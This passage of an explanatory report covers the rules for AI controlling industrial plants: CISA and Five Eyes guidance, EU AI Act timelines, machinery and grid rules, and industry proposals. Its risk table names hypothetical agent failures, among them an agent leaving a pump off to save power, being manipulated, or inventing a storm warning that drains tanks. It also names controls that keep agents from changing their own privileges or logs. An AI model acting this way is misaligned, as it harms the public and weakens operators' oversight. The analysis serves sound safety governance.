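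For the small water tank, this rules out letting a language model decide when to cut the pump's power at 1,000 mm, but a model could still choose set points well below that level if something else cuts the power.

The advice on ordinary control is softer. The agencies advise owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. If a system only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the site's existing change procedure, but the agencies urge caution with systems that act directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Even for AI that updates control logic, the highest of the four grades of authority, they suggest safeguards rather than a ban, including safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person can intervene.

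The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An agent with write access needs some path in, and the agencies mainly say that any new path should go through the site's usual approvals and jump hosts.

Owners should also decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the site returns to conventional automation or manual operation. Conventional automation is the more realistic choice for most sites, since few organisations think they could operate manually for more than two days.

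Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A waterworks that replaces a worn-out pump drive could unintentionally acquire an AI system and a new external link. The agencies advise owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI in a product and where its model runs, report signs that it can give bad advice, and let the operator turn it off.

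They also work through a fictional business case for AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and cuts downtime by 25%. One requirement is that false alarms are rare, which can be hard to achieve when real failures are rare too. If a generator fails once every five years and the system wrongly predicts a failure in 5% of months, staff will get three false alarms for each real failure.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

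On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five groups. The examples in the last column apply them to the water company.

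| Group | What can go wrong | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An agent that writes reports can also change set points |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permission only once, or separates agents poorly | Permission to fill a tank for a test still works a month later |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or somebody manipulates it | An agent leaves the pump off to save electricity |
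| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass errors to one another | One agent invents a storm warning and another drains ten tanks |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the result | A tank overflows after three agents have each changed the plan |

Several of the agencies' detailed recommendations would suit a plant well. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and should run where they can't alter the logs. Organisations should increase an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it again after failures. The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding dangerous interactions between parts as well as faults in single parts. That could help with cases like Hatch, where each computer worked as its designers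 intended.

However, the agencies wrote this guidance for IT environments. For governance in OT, they refer readers to the December principles, which discuss agents only briefly. An owner who wants to give a language-model agent write access therefore has detailed advice about agents in IT and AI in OT, but little about agents in OT.

"Low-risk" is also open to interpretation. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Moving the tank's set point from 650 to 700 mm could count as low-risk on all three, so the guidance doesn't clearly exclude an agent at grade three. It does list resets among the actions that need a human checkpoint, so an agent like Le and Stadler's, which restarts computers and tank processes during an intrusion, would have to ask a person first.

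### What binds in Europe

The table lists the main binding rules in Europe and the United States that could reach AI with control authority.

| Rule | AI that it reaches | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in some other services | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Safety components of products such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
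| EU Machinery Regulation | AI that performs safety functions in machines | January 2027, with more AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| US grid standards (CIP) | Software on computers whose misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes | Already in force |
| New York's order to utilities | All AI in utility operations, for reporting only | September 2026 |

The EU AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. Chemical plants aren't among the listed infrastructure, so a controller like the one at ENEOS would more likely come under the Act's rules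 for products, if it came under the Act at all.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by 16 months, and the National Law Review confirms that the delay includes critical infrastructure. For regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that applying the rules without them would have raised companies' costs too much.

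The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the introductory text, a system meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function.

Suppose a learned controller sets the pump speed at the water tank to save electricity. Its purpose is optimisation, so it has no safety function under the first part of the definition. It could still qualify as a safety component under the second part if its failure would flood a street. Because the separate float switch would normally prevent that, the provider has a good argument that the controller doesn't qualify, but the argument would be much weaker without the switch. An AI system that decides when to cut the pump to prevent a flood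 would clearly qualify. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, further provisions on the definition apply from August 2028.

Separating the two kinds of system this way is sensible because it gives owners a reason to keep independent protection. But the distinction depends on what the provider says a system is for, much as the first American grid standards depended on which assets companies called critical. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure also generally assess their own compliance, since the Act reserves outside assessment for certain products and biometric systems.

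A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. The company that makes the language model may never have intended it to run a waterworks. If a water company builds an agent on that model and uses it for a safety function, the water company may become the provider, with all the provider's duties. A small utility could take on these duties without realising it.

Systems already in use are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. This exemption helps a fixed controller, which may run unchanged for 15 years, more than an agent, whose vendor may replace the underlying AI model several times a year. Any of those replacements might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many municipal waterworks, must comply by 2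 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. It covers the machines that manufacturers sell, such as robots and presses, but generally not how a whole plant is run. Manufacturers need an outside assessment when a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. A machine with some autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, a requirement much like a runtime check.

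Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then follow one set of rules instead of two overlapping ones. Between January 2027 and that date, however, they will have to design AI safety functions before all the AI requirements are in place.

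### How far the American grid rules reach

The CIP standards regulate computers according to how their loss or misuse could affect the grid, whether or not their software uses AI. An agent that can change the output of large generators from a major control centre would be part of a system rated at least medium impact, and the company would have to control who can access it and manage changes to its software.

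The 15-minute test leaves out some AI that could do serious harm. If a model recommends too little spare generation for the night, the consequences may not appear until the next morning. So a company could reasonably conclude that the standards don't cover the computer running the model, even if operators nearly always follow its advice.

A cloud-hosted model poses a different difficulty, because the standards require companies to control physical access, train staff and manage software changes. This is straightforward when the computer is in the company's own building, but a cloud provider may move a model between data centres and update it on its own schedule. The grid company would then struggle to show an auditor which machine sent a command, who had physical access to it, or what had changed since the last test. NERC opened a project on third-party cloud services in 2023. The virtualisation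 standards that take effect in 2028 address the narrower problem of sharing a computer among several virtual machines, rather than running them on another company's computers.

For now, a grid company can probably use a cloud model most easily by exporting data to it and having operators consider its advice. This matches the December principles, although companies would do it mainly to avoid bringing the model under the CIP standards.

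American waterworks face fewer requirements. Since the EPA withdrew its 2023 memorandum, no federal rule seems to require an outside check before a waterworks gives an agent write access.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Engineers need technical standards to turn a general duty, such as making a system robust, into something they can test. CISA and its partners found that current international AI standards mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of OT. They point owners to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which cover the security of AI models and their data but do not specify how often an AI shutdown system is allowed to fail.

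ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, comes closer. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI controller, and AI tools that help engineers design safety systems. It classifies uses by how much the AI can affect safety, from AI that makes automatic decisions within the safety function to AI that is separated enough that it cannot affect that function, as the float switch's wiring ensures at the tank.

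A technical report provides information but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to set such requirements. In the meantime, engineers rely on IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at integrity level 2 and above. The recommendation was aimed at older kinds of AI, but it would be even harder for a language model to pass the kind of verification the standard requires.

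The December principles refer owners to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and covers AI in every sector. The framework can help a company decide who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't set limits for equipment such as pumps.

### How practice compares with the advice

The best-documented AI controllers follow some of the December advice but not all of it. Google's system and the ENEOS controller began operating before the agencies published the advice, so their owners weren't ignoring it.

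| Advice | Google's data-centre cooling | ENEOS distillation column | Joo and Kim's test plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model makes safety decisions | No language model | No language model | Fixed logic checks every command |
| Limit active control without a human in the loop | Acts every five minutes, and people can override it | Adjusts valves without approval, and operators can take over | Acts every ten minutes without approval |
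| Push data out, with no standing connection back in | The cloud sends instructions back to the site | Not described publicly | Commands go to the plant through the check |
| Keep a way back to non-AI control | Yes | Yes | The PLC keeps running the equipment |

All three systems act without approval. People who work with narrow controllers can fairly complain that the advice doesn't distinguish enough between those controllers and language models. The agencies define AI so broadly that it includes ladder logic, the usual language of PLC programs, and some safety instrumented systems. The document concentrates on machine learning and language models, and its advice on human involvement covers both. If applied strictly, that advice would treat the ENEOS controller, which has reportedly been in routine use for more than four years, much like a newly installed agent.

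Operators at ENEOS would have time to approve each valve adjustment, but requiring approval would probably not be very useful, because people who approve long runs of good proposals tend to stop checking them carefully. If the controller adjusted the valves as often as the operators used to, it would produce 48 proposals in a 12-hour shift, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 24 minutes. For ten such columns, reviewing would take four hours, the most an operator should spend on such work.

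The advice on human approval does seem too broad for a controller with a few bounded outputs, backed by independent protection, but the complaint is much weaker for the rest of the advice. ENEOS's trial period and conventional backups are close to what the agencies recommend, and they are a large part of why the controller's record is reassuring.

### Is voluntary advice enough?

CISA and its partners state that following their principles is voluntary. OT owners already had plenty of voluntary advice, and many still left their controllers exposed. The same could happen with agents, because the owner would again bear only part of the harm from an accident. In their May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also observe that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations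 have evidently gone beyond the advice already.

How fast this is happening is less clear. Lee, the head of Dragos, writes that industry is adopting AI faster than it is monitoring its operational systems. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain, who runs e2e-assure, said that adoption across industrial and critical infrastructure was still limited and that companies are far from able to secure AI even in IT. Both companies sell security services. The two accounts are compatible if most industrial AI still only reads data, in which case regulators have some time before agents with write access become common.

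There are also good reasons not to write detailed rules too early. The EU passed its law first and then had to delay it because the standards weren't ready. The agencies issued their advice much earlier in the technology's spread than comparable advice came for OT, and before any publicly known accident in which an agent damaged critical equipment. Owners who want to act carefully can use it now, but better advice is unlikely to change the minds of those who don't.

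### What the OT Cyber Coalition wants

In October 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group whose founders include companies that sell OT security, asked CISA for a directive that would bind federal civilian agencies. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that these agencies use more than 8,000 owned or leased buildings, including laboratories and hospitals, with automated heating, power and water systems. The coalition cited the attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, but the directive would not cover those systems because CISA can issue one only to federal agencies.

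A binding rule doesn't guarantee results. Government auditors found that federal agencies had not carried out OT security steps that were already mandatory, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). Somebody has to check compliance, as FERC's auditors do for the grid.

On 17 November, the OT Cyber Coalition published a broader set of proposals, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruptions. They include stronger requirements for secure design, protection for old equipment that owners can't update, and more money for operators that can't afford security, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security*.

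The coalition is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, not with owners who let AI run their equipment. These concerns overlap in the second area. AI that only detects an intruder needs no write access, but AI that responds by blocking traffic or restarting a controller can stop a process. A government that encourages this kind of response would be encouraging a form of AI control, and would need to ask for the same limits and fallback as for any other agent.

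John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations were good but that the industry had needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He argued that people who write such advice often don't understand how hard it is to replace or even isolate old equipment without disrupting essential services. He is right about the equipment, but NIST published the first final edition of its OT security guide in 2011, so owners have had much of this advice for 15 years. Many small operators have lacked the money and staff to follow it, which makes the coalition's request for funding at least as important as its technical recommendations.
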